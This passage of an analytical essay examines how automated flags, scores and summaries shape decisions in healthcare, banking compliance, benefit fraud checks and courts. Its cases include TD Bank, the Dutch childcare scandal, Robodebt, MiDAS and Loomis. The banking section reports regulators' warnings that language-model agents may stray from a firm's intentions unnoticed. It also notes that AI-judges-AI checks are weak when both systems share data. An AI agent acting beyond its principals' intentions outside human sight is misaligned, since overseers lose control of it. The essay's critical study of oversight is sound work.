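Software like MASAI's is a device because it analyses images. The FDA also classes sepsis alerts as devices, because they give a specific diagnostic output and support urgent decisions. It lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify for the exemption if they also meet the fourth condition. Summaries, the least tested of these tools, are therefore the most likely to fall outside device regulation.

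For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing data. In one of the agency's examples, the software suggests treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline, so a doctor can check the match. In another, software trained on 100,000 cases recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the condition because the doctor can't see which information it used or what most influenced the recommendation.

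Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", and according to a commentary in the National Law Review, the term could cover many healthcare settings. FDA's examples give some indication of what it means. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts future heart problems, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted problems in the next 24 hours.

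According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, FDA has also relaxed its requirement that exempt software offer a list of options, and will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. This avoids padding the list with bad choices, but it also means that the clinician can simply agree instead of having to choose between options.

Independent review is realistic when software applies a published guideline to a few known facts, but much less so when it uses a statistical model. A doctor can learn from a description of the developers' tests how often a model is right, but not whether it is right about the patient in front of her. The FDA also wants doctors to be able to judge whether the test data resemble their own patients. Wong and colleagues needed thousands of visits at each site to find that Michigan and Emory required very different thresholds. A hospital would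 have to do that kind of analysis, since a doctor can't do it between appointments.

Even when a decision isn't urgent, a doctor may not have time to check the evidence behind a recommendation. In one of the FDA's examples, software ranks cancer drugs and gives the doctor full reports of the studies behind the ranking. If she read three reports per patient at 15 minutes each, 12 patients would take nine hours. The developer can state that it expects users to have enough time, but the clinic decides how long appointments last. Showing doctors the evidence doesn't guarantee careful review either. The dermatology physicians who used CORA often gave up correct answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one.

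FDA's approach is reasonable in principle. Doctors rely every day on laboratory results that they can't verify, because someone else has tested the equipment. Similarly, the law puts software under FDA oversight unless clinicians can check its reasoning. The approach is weaker when software avoids oversight because clinicians could check it, but they don't have time to do so. This is especially a problem for summaries. To review the basis of Mrs Smith's summary independently, the care manager would have to read her record, which is the work the council bought the software to avoid.

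## Credit, transaction alerts and risk dashboards in finance

The misleading summary delays Mrs Smith's visit, but a care manager does eventually see her. When a bank's monitoring software doesn't flag a payment, usually nobody ever looks at it. Banks could hardly check every payment, since one that handles 10 million a month would need about 1,000 full-time staff to spend a single minute on each.

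### From a payment to a closed account

Banks must look for signs of money laundering. In the United States, a bank that finds them files a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury. The table shows a simplified month at a hypothetical bank, with one payment per alert.

| Step | Result | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring rules and models | 5,000 alerts from 10 million payments | Software |
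| Alert score | 3,000 low-scoring alerts closed | Software |
| Analysts | 1,900 alerts closed, 100 reported | A person, for each alert |
| Account review | Accounts with two reports in a year closed | A committee, working from a list |

People examine 2,000 payments, or 0.02% of the total. The others triggered no alert, which means only that they matched none of the patterns the bank chose to look for.

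Suppose a café owner at this bank deposits between $9,000 and $9,900 in cash each week. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and criminals sometimes split their deposits to stay below that figure, so a rule flags her. Her alert score is 40 points for the pattern plus 15 for each earlier alert. If the score reaches 60, a language model drafts a suspicious-activity report.

Her first alert scores 40. An analyst spends four minutes on it and closes it with the note "unusual, keep watching". A second analyst does the same with her second alert, which scores 55. The third alert scores 70 and comes with a draft that correctly describes three alerts in five months for deposits just under the limit. A third analyst signs the draft. Nothing about the café has changed, and 30 of the 70 points come from the bank's own earlier alerts.

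The deposits continue, the bank files a second report, and the committee closes her account. Three analysts and the committee have handled her case, and none of them has asked how much a café of that size takes in each week. US law forbids the bank from telling her about the reports, so she can't correct them.

A bank needs only suspicion to file a report. That is a sensible standard for passing information to investigators but a poor one for closing someone's account. The bank still has an incentive to close the account, because it loses one customer's fees if it is wrong, but risks a large penalty if it keeps a money launderer's account open.

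### The payments TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank paid such a penalty in 2024, when it pleaded guilty in a US money-laundering case. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank had intentionally excluded several types of transaction from automated monitoring. These included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments between US banks.

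TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from five employees. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties.

A dashboard can easily hide a gap like this. A manager at such a bank could see that analysts had dealt with every alert within 30 days, and that figure could be accurate while covering only 8% of the volume. Faster or more careful analysts would not have helped with the rest, because payments outside the system can't produce alerts.

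Staff can notice suspicious customers without software, but TD Bank also restricted what they could report. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) quotes the Justice Department's finding that the bank told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers.

The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes a monitoring programme that stayed "effectively static" from 2014 to 2022 despite known deficiencies, at a bank that prioritised a "flat cost paradigm". People at the bank chose what to leave out of monitoring, so the case is not an example of drift. Nor was it the sort of tested delegation that could justify leaving payments unexamined.

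Full coverage might not have caught everything either. The $670 million was about one dollar in every 27,000 that went unmonitored, so even a good system would have had to find very few bad payments among many ordinary ones. For the same reason, a small random sample of unflagged payments could easily have missed the networks.

### Language-model agents that close alerts

Suppliers now offer language-model agents that investigate alerts and close the ones that look harmless. In FinTech Global's *Who is the owner of compliance decisions in automated systems?*, Andrew Davies of the compliance software company ComplyAdvantage claims that low-risk false positives can make up as much as 85% of an analyst's manual workload. He calls automating their triage a "defensive necessity".

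Suppose the hypothetical bank gives its 2,000 remaining alerts to an agent, which closes 1,700 of them and gets 99% of those closures right, leaving 17 closed wrongly. If 100 of the 2,000 alerts deserved a report, the agent has missed 17% of the reportable cases despite being 99% accurate on the alerts it closed. Hurried analysts might miss even more, so the bank needs to measure their miss rate before it can compare them with the agent.

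Suppliers disagree about what a person still has to decide. Janet Bastiman of Napier AI, quoted in the same article, says that a human must decide whether to discount, escalate or report an alert. But she accepts automatic discounting under a rule that people have reviewed beforehand and tied to a risk assessment. People then decide which kinds of alert to discount, and software decides whether a particular alert is of that kind. This delegation can be legitimate, but telling an examiner that an analyst decided each case would be misleading.

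Supervisors have published warnings about such agents but few measurements. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted on 12 sound practices for AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Financial Stability Board releases ‘sound practices’ for AI adoption* (2026). A Reuters report, published as TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), adds that the draft warned of agents straying from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. The Reuters report also cites a survey in which 52% of financial-sector respondents were piloting or using agents, but the figure covers every kind of task.

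The drafts that agents write raise a separate concern. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes* (2025) record that some participants worried about overreliance on language models to summarise documents without human accountability. This is an opinion from industry and academic advisers, and neither it nor the FSB's warning measures how often an agent closes an alert it should have escalated. To find out, a bank has to have analysts work through a sample of the agent's closed alerts using the original records.

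### A loan officer with three exceptions

People in lending usually know that a score matters, but the rules around it can leave them little to decide. Suppose a branch receives 200 loan applications a month and refuses applicants who score below 640. The bank allows exceptions, but caps them at 3% of the loans the branch makes. If 70 applicants score below 640 and the branch makes 100 loans, its officer can approve at most three of the 70, and at least 67 are refused because of their scores.

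If the officer reads all 70 files and finds ten people she would lend to, she still has to refuse seven of them. Her override rate looks very low because head office capped it before she read anything, so it doesn't measure how often she disagrees with the score.

A price grid restricts her in the same way after approval. Suppose it sets the interest rate at 11.9% a year for scores of 640 to 679 and 9.4% for scores of 680 to 719. On a five-year loan of $15,000, an applicant who scores 679 pays about $1,100 more than one who scores 680. Even if the officer is sure that the two applicants are equally likely to repay, the grid doesn't let her offer them the same rate.

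Banks have good reasons to limit officers' discretion. Officers can misjudge applicants they like, and when they have discretion over prices, similar borrowers can pay different rates because of their race or how hard they bargain. A strict cap on exceptions can be sensible if the bank has checked how its past exceptions performed. But under such a cap officers can do very little for most applicants, so an applicant who wants a different answer needs to reach whoever sets the cut-off.

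In October 2026 the US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, formalised the use of two newer credit scores alongside the older Classic FICO, according to ABA Banking Journal. If these scores disagree as much as the two models in the university admissions experiment did, a borrower near a cut-off may be approved or refused depending on which score her lender uses.

### Credit ratings as a precedent

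A risk dashboard gives a manager a grade or colour for each loan or investment. She can treat the grade as one opinion among several until a rule sets what she must do when it changes. Changes in credit ratings triggered required actions like this long before anyone used AI to grade risk.

Agencies such as Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and they have long called these grades opinions. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds with high ratings from agencies it recognised. Later rules restricted money-market funds to highly rated debt, and many pension funds wrote rating limits into their investment mandates.

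Suppose a fund may hold only investment-grade bonds, and a rating agency downgrades one of the fund's bonds to just below that grade. The manager has to sell it even if she has studied the borrower's accounts and still considers the borrower sound. Other funds with the same limit must sell too, which can push the price down further than the change in risk justifies.

The opposite error did more damage before 2008. A top credit rating allowed investors to buy mortgage-backed securities without examining the mortgages, and many of those securities later collapsed. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and use other standards of creditworthiness.

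That took away some of the ratings' legal force, but small funds without a team of credit analysts still need somebody else's opinion, and private mandates can keep limits that regulators have dropped. An institution that wants its own dashboard to remain advisory therefore has to look for limits and triggers based on the grades, and make sure that somebody has the time and skill to form a different view.

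### Voting advice

Fund managers are short of time when they vote their shares. A manager with shares in 3,000 companies, each with ten proposals a year, must cast 30,000 votes. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, much of it during a few months in spring. Many managers buy recommendations from ISS or Glass Lewis, and some have set their systems to follow the advice automatically unless someone intervenes.

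The better evidence of whether advisers control a fund's votes is what happens to a recommendation that breaks the fund's own policy, and whether anyone at the fund notices before the vote. Frequent agreement with the advice doesn't prove control, because advisers also apply voting policies that their clients have written.

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management business began replacing outside advisers on shareholder votes at US companies with an in-house AI tool called Proxy IQ. Such a tool can follow the manager's own policy more closely, and it reduces the influence that two advisory firms have over many shareholders. But reviewing 30,000 votes still takes 5,000 hours. If the same small team approves the tool's recommendations without reading them, it is relying on the tool just as it relied on the outside advisers.

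### What US model-risk guidance covers

Banks have an established way to check a model before they rely on it. US regulators set it out in 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7, which three agencies replaced on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Both versions are based on independent scrutiny of the model, known as "effective challenge". Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

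The bank would first enter the model behind the café owner's alert score in an inventory, with enough information to understand its risks. Validators would then examine the design, preferably before anyone used the model. They might ask why each earlier alert adds 15 points. They would also compare the scores with actual outcomes, and the bank would keep monitoring the model in case its customers or products changed.

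Comparing scores with real outcomes is hard here because a bank often never learns whether a customer it reported was laundering money. If it uses its own reports as the outcome, the test becomes circular, because a high score produces a draft report, an analyst signs it, and the signed report counts as evidence that the score was right. To avoid this, the validators would need analysts to judge some cases without seeing the score.

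The 2026 guidance also defines a model fairly narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based processes that don't use such theories, as well as generative AI and agents. Much of the café owner's case may therefore fall outside the guidance.

| Step | Likely position under the guidance |
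|---|---|
| Rule that flags deposits just under $10,000 | Outside, if no statistical theory lies behind it |
| Alert score | Inside if the bank estimated it statistically, outside if it is a simple tally of points |
| Language model's draft report | Outside |
| Policy of closing accounts after two reports | Outside |

Banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for tools that the guidance leaves out. But each of these steps may belong to a different department, and the validators who approve the score may not know that two signed reports will lead to a closed account. Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the FSB, proposes checking the whole system instead, including its data, permissions and human decision points. Certavixx sells into this market, but its reasoning is sound, because the same language model carries very different risks when it summarises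 research, recommends a loan decision or makes payments.

The guidance is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a wrongly closed account might barely count as model risk if the bank lost no money.

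The 2026 text also replaced a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, and the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. In announcing the changes, the OCC said the three agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

### Regulators' doubts about human review

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said the usual approach to validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as generative AI and agents spread. They thought it unrealistic to insist on understanding how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. According to the summary, AI agents also posed a challenge to the idea of keeping a "human-in-the-loop", and several participants wanted more testing,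 monitoring and limits on outcomes.

These are the views of regulated firms, which would benefit from less demanding validation, and the Bank's record of them is not an endorsement. Several firms praised the UK's existing model-risk rules as pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, but they were not asking for deregulation.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that Bank of England and FSB executives also consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. At the café owner's bank, that person would be responsible for how earlier alerts raise later scores, an effect none of the three analysts could see from a single file.

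The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. By the account of the trading-software company ipushpull, in ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, it distinguishes four levels of human oversight:

- a person decides everything;
- AI acts, but a person approves each stage;
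- AI runs the process while a person monitors it and can step in;
- AI acts without anyone reviewing it in real time.

Supervisors are expected to work out for themselves which level a firm is at. The levels are a useful start, but an analyst who signs a report drafted for her is at the second level whether she spends 40 minutes or 40 seconds on it. A supervisor would need to know how long she took, what she opened and how often she changed the draft.

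That information is hard to get from outside. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026) is non-binding, and the data sources it lists are mostly firms' reports, examinations, meetings and surveys. Only a few authorities told IOSCO that they monitor anything in real time. An examiner who relies on a firm's description of its oversight may learn only what the firm's policy requires.

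Some regulators are considering whether AI could do part of the checking. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop*, IOSCO's report mentions members' experiments with "AI as a judge", in which one system assesses another. Certavixx warns that such a check is weak if both systems share models or data. If both learned from analysts who treated every cash business as suspicious, the second system would probably approve the first one's report on the café.

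The FSB's June draft suggested keeping human approval for high-risk actions, such as financial transactions above a set amount. It also said firms could consider treating agents as "synthetic employees". According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB dropped that idea from its final report in October and cautioned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

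Requiring human approval only above a threshold is a reasonable use of limited staff time, but it brings back the cut-off problem, because software decides every case below the threshold. The amount of money involved is also a poor measure of harm to the customer. Closing the café owner's account moves only her own balance out of the bank, so a threshold based on transaction size might never send her case to a person, even though she could be unable to pay her staff.

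## Fraud flags in tax and benefit compliance

Tax and benefit agencies use flags much as banks use transaction alerts, to choose a few files for someone to check. A flag usually means that a claim looks like earlier claims that were wrong, which is a reason to check it but weak evidence about the particular claimant. However, an agency can stop a payment or demand money back while it is still unsure whether the claim is wrong. The claimant then has to prove that she was entitled to the money, and if she can't find a receipt from three years ago, she may owe as much as someone who lied.

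This happened to many thousands of parents in the Netherlands, whose government resigned over the childcare-benefit scandal in January 2021. A biased, self-learning risk model selected some of their files, and accounts of the case often focus on it, but harsh rules caused much of the harm. Two simpler systems in Australia and Michigan caused similar harm without any machine learning.

### The Dutch risk model

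The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare and normally pays before it has checked the claim. If a later check finds a problem, the parent owes money she has already spent. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the system. From 2011 the benefits agency, then part of the tax administration, focused increasingly on fraud, particularly after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim allowances in their names.

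In 2013 the agency began using a risk-classification model for childcare and housing allowances. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. Each month the model scored new and changed claims from 0 to 1 by comparing them with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. In principle, employees checked every claim that scored above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring claims below that.

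An employee decided whether a parent was entitled to the money, but the tax administration told the authority that this employee did not know why the system had selected the case. Suppose the system picked a claim because the nursery was 40 kilometres from the family's home. An employee who knew this could ask about the distance and learn that the mother works near the nursery. An employee who knew only that the system ranked the claim as risky would have to search the whole file for a problem. Hiding the reason can keep employees from fixating on it, but it also keeps them from noticing when it is a bad reason.

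One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationals can receive the allowance if they live in the country lawfully, but no indicator measured lawful residence. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, confirmed that the agency used the nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax administration said the indicator had been in use since 2013. The authority found its use unnecessary and discriminatory. The agency had dropped the indicator before that finding because it no longer helped to predict errors.

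### From a missing document to a fraud label

The model selected almost 93,000 claims between April 2013 and November 2019, about 26,000 of them for childcare. Employees reduced or stopped the allowance in 60% to 70% of cases. This rate may overstate how good the model was at finding incorrect claims, because employees could also stop an allowance when a parent had not sent enough documents.

The agency later examined how its employees had handled 1,200 of these claims and 1,200 selected in other ways, and published the results as *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The sample included 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and employees had stopped. Employees wrote to 92 of these parents for information and got no complete reply from 88, but sent a reminder to only six. By law, they had to send a reminder and wait for its deadline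 to pass before stopping the allowance. In some processes, the agency sent the reminder and stopped the allowance at the same time.

Until October 2019 the agency, with the support of the highest administrative court, could reclaim a whole year's allowance if a parent could not prove that she had paid her own share in full. If childcare cost €15,000, of which the state paid €12,000 and the parent €3,000, a parent with receipts for only €2,500 could have to repay the full €12,000 because she couldn't account for €500. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the committee that investigated the scandal cited a letter demanding €125,000 within a short time.

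The agency could then label the parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and she could lose the right to a personal payment plan as a result. It applied this label after 3,085 of the model's 26,054 childcare selections, or 12%, compared with 1% for housing. In some periods, any debt above a certain amount led directly to the label. The agency was using the size of the debt as evidence of intent, even though the all-or-nothing repayment rule had made the debt so large. A parent with a high score could therefore receive an official finding close to fraud without anyone showing that she had lied.

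Employees could also mark a claimant for "deviating treatment", which sent all her later claims and changes to a manual check. They used this mark in 91 of the 100 stopped childcare claims that the model had selected, and in 51 of the 100 in the comparison group. A bank's earlier alerts can similarly raise a customer's later risk score, although the agency's study found that its repeat manual checks seldom led to new requests for evidence.

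### Separating the model from the law

The agency found no sign that people selected by the model fared worse than people selected in other ways, as would be expected if the model had made employees harsher. Employees telephoned a claimant or a third party in 140 of the 1,200 model-selected cases, compared with 83 of the others. When childcare claimants did not reply fully, employees sent a reminder to 32% of those the model had selected and 7% of the comparison group.

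Figures from the recovery scheme also suggest that the model was not the main way people became victims of the scandal. In January 2024 the agency reported that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model had selected were recognised victims. By then the state had recognised more than 30,000 victims, so the model had not selected most of them. Many had come under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies.

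This evidence has limits. The researchers were the agency's own employees, though two outside professors checked the design and results. The researchers examined procedure and did not reassess whether any claim deserved selection or any repayment was fair. The childcare comparison group consisted of people with high allowances, whom the agency also considered risky, and the housing comparison group turned out to be unsuitable. The researchers also took equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased claims from both groups, so they could compare how employees had reached those outcomes but could not tell whether the model's selections led to more stopped payments.

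In my view, the law largely determined how harshly the agency treated people, and the model helped determine who received that treatment. A 2022 government analysis found that the people selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality. Even if employees then treated everyone alike, a biased selection exposed these groups more often to rules that could ruin them. Under milder rules, the same selection would still have been discriminatory, but many of those people would have lost a few weeks to a check instead of losing their savings.

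Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that agencies often introduce predictive tools alongside other policy changes, which makes the tool's own effect hard to isolate. A researcher could try to isolate it here by comparing families who scored just above 0.8 with similar families who scored just below it, if few of those below it were checked. But the government has said it cannot reconstruct how the model selected claims.

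The parliamentary committee published its findings in February 2024 as *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It criticised the model for using statistically irrelevant indicators and failing to correct for bias, and found that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the agency had confused claims likely to contain errors with claims likely to be fraudulent. The committee's main conclusion, as its chair, van Nispen (2024), put it, was that all three branches of the state had been blind in a hardened political climate. A speech given when the Tweede Kamer (2024) received the report described people who became "fraudsters" overnight, and warnings that nobody acted on.

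The committee told the Dutch House of Representatives in written answers that it had not investigated officials' intentions, so its findings can't show whether anyone deliberately used nationality to single people out. The data protection authority, however, could find discrimination without showing intent.

The agency stopped using the model in July 2020. It says it can't check every claim by hand, and in 2024 it was piloting a new selection model for housing allowances. In a 2026 report, the Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission on discrimination, questioned public bodies' use of risky profiling.

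### Averaged income in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015 and ended in 2019, based its decisions on simple arithmetic. Benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. The system spread the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and treated any difference from the reported earnings as a possible overpayment.

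Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her earnings across the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She appears to owe A$5,850, although she reported everything correctly.

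Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she didn't reply or couldn't find them, the system could calculate a debt from her average income without anyone checking it.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The Federal Court later recorded that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people on this basis and had collected A$751 million. These debts had no legal basis, although some of the people had probably been overpaid a little. The government cancelled debts, refunded payments and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a settlement that the court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

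### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software determine that people had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared claimants' reports with information from employers. It could spread wages evenly over a quarter, producing the same kind of false mismatch as Robodebt. It then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer used. If they didn't answer within about ten days, the system could issue a fraud determination.

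The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, on top of repaying them. Someone who had received $5,000 could therefore owe $25,000 before interest, and the state could take the money from her wages or tax refund.

The agency reviewed its fraud determinations and published these results in 2017.

| Who made the determination | Cases reviewed | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
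| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated determinations. The difference between the two rows suggests that people caught some errors, though they may also have handled different kinds of cases. Human involvement was still a poor safeguard if 44% of the findings that involved a person were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

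Neither system needed to learn from data. A spreadsheet could average the income and compare it with what the claimant had reported. An agency that reviewed only its machine-learning systems would therefore have missed both schemes. The serious error was treating a mismatch as proof of a debt, or a failure to reply as proof of fraud. A more accurate model might have flagged fewer innocent people, but the same rules would have applied to those it did flag.

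### Failures that the inquiries have in common

The Dutch inquiries and Australia's royal commission, which reported in 2023, found failures well beyond the software. Michigan had audits and lawsuits but no public inquiry on this scale, so less is known about how its managers made decisions.

In both countries, lawyers raised doubts early. Australian government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. An outside law firm reached a similar view in draft advice in 2018, but the department never had the advice finalised. In 2017 a lawyer at the Dutch agency advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The agency's director acknowledged in April 2019 that its answers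 had been incorrect or incomplete.

Complaints did not lead to wider changes because the agencies treated each one as a separate problem. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal ruled against debts calculated from averaged income. The department accepted these rulings for the people concerned and did not appeal, so it avoided a binding decision and went on averaging other people's incomes. In the Dutch sample of 600 childcare claims selected by the model, 67 people filed an objection or asked for a revision, and 46 succeeded. Such a high success rate was a good reason to check the files of parents who hadn't challenged a decision.

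Both governments had also counted on the money. Australia's 2015 budget included more than A$1 billion in expected savings from the new checks, so stopping them would leave a gap. The Dutch government expected extra spending on enforcement to pay for itself. A manager who found that many debts were wrong therefore had to report a financial shortfall as well as a legal problem.

No one was responsible for the whole process in either country. One Australian department oversaw social security law and another ran the debt system. In the Netherlands, the social affairs ministry was responsible for childcare policy, an agency under the finance ministry applied it, and the courts upheld the strict reading. Each institution could regard the overall result as someone else's responsibility. To avoid this, an agency would have to give one official the duty to follow a case from the first flag to the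 last repayment, and the power to stop all similar cases if the process was producing wrong debts.

### Canada's register of helpful systems

Outsiders would find it hard to tell from an official description whether a flag works like those in the Dutch case. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines the descriptions of all 409 systems in the Canadian government's first federal AI register, published in November 2025. About 86% are for the government's own employees. Many entries describe tools that save time or help staff set priorities, and decisions formally remain with people. But Das and colleagues write that the systems that flag unusual cases or patterns "decide what deserves attention".

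Fuzzy Search, a border agency system, searches 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. It ranks possible matches and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. The entry contains almost no information about how officers review these flags, so readers can't tell whether an officer may ignore one or must stop the traveller.

Another system identifies employment insurance cases in which recalculating would not change the result. That could save a lot of pointless work, but if nobody reviews those cases, mistakes may go unnoticed, as with the claims that software cleared at the hypothetical benefits agency.

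Das and colleagues studied only what departments had written, so their findings don't show that Canadian officers defer to flags. The register may also be incomplete. It has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications. To find out how binding a flag is, an examiner would need the instructions officers receive and a sample of flagged cases, including some in which an officer decided not to act.

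## Risk scores, summaries and drafts in courts and legal work

People stopped at a border because a system flagged them seldom learn why. Courts are more open. A defence lawyer can dispute a risk score, a judge usually has to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. But these safeguards can correct an error only if somebody notices it, and some errors are much easier to notice than others.

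### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with data on other offenders. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales.

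The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The judge nevertheless cited "the risk assessment tools," Loomis's history and the seriousness of the crime when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in confinement and five under supervision.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. COMPAS reports must warn judges that the developer keeps secret how the tool weights its inputs, and that some studies have raised questions about whether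 it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

These conditions are hard to enforce. The sentencing judge said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. But a judge who has seen a score can't easily know what he would have done without it. COMPAS also relies largely on criminal history, so most people with high scores will have a record that a judge can cite as an independent reason for the sentence. Loomis's report, for example, listed 12 earlier arrests. However, Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, so the case is weak evidence that the score affected the sentence.

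Law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could follow the court's instructions in practice, because a high score makes a minimum sentence much less likely. Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record. That would help an appeal court assess whether the reasons are good, but not whether the judge decided from the score and came up with the reasons afterwards.

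According to the ruling, Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tools don't take into account. An examiner who found an override rate of 1% would have reason to ask why it was so low. Institutions rarely publish figures like the 10%.

### What judges did with pretrial scores

Judges often ignore risk scores. In 2011 Kentucky made a score a mandatory part of bail decisions, with release without cash bail as the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases there for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). If judges had followed the recommendations, they would have released 90% of defendants immediately without cash bail, but they released 29% at the first decision. The law changed how judges set bail, but it increased releases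 only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Stevenson compared periods before and after a change in the law, so other changes could have affected her results. Two randomised trials of another score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), avoid this problem. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and a local formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. In both trials, the researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to judges in only about half of them, so they could measure how often judges' decisions matched the recommendation when the judges hadn't seen it.

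*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide at a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from a paper file without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The percentages below follow from the published tables.

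| | Dane County, not shown | Dane County, shown | Utah, not shown | Utah, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge set cash bail despite a release recommendation | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge released despite a recommendation against it | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

When judges saw the PSA's recommendation, their agreement with it rose by about six percentage points in both places, although agreement was already far higher in Dane County. Judges there agreed in 76% of cases when they saw the recommendation, but they would have agreed in 70% without seeing it, so the 76% overstates how much they deferred to it.

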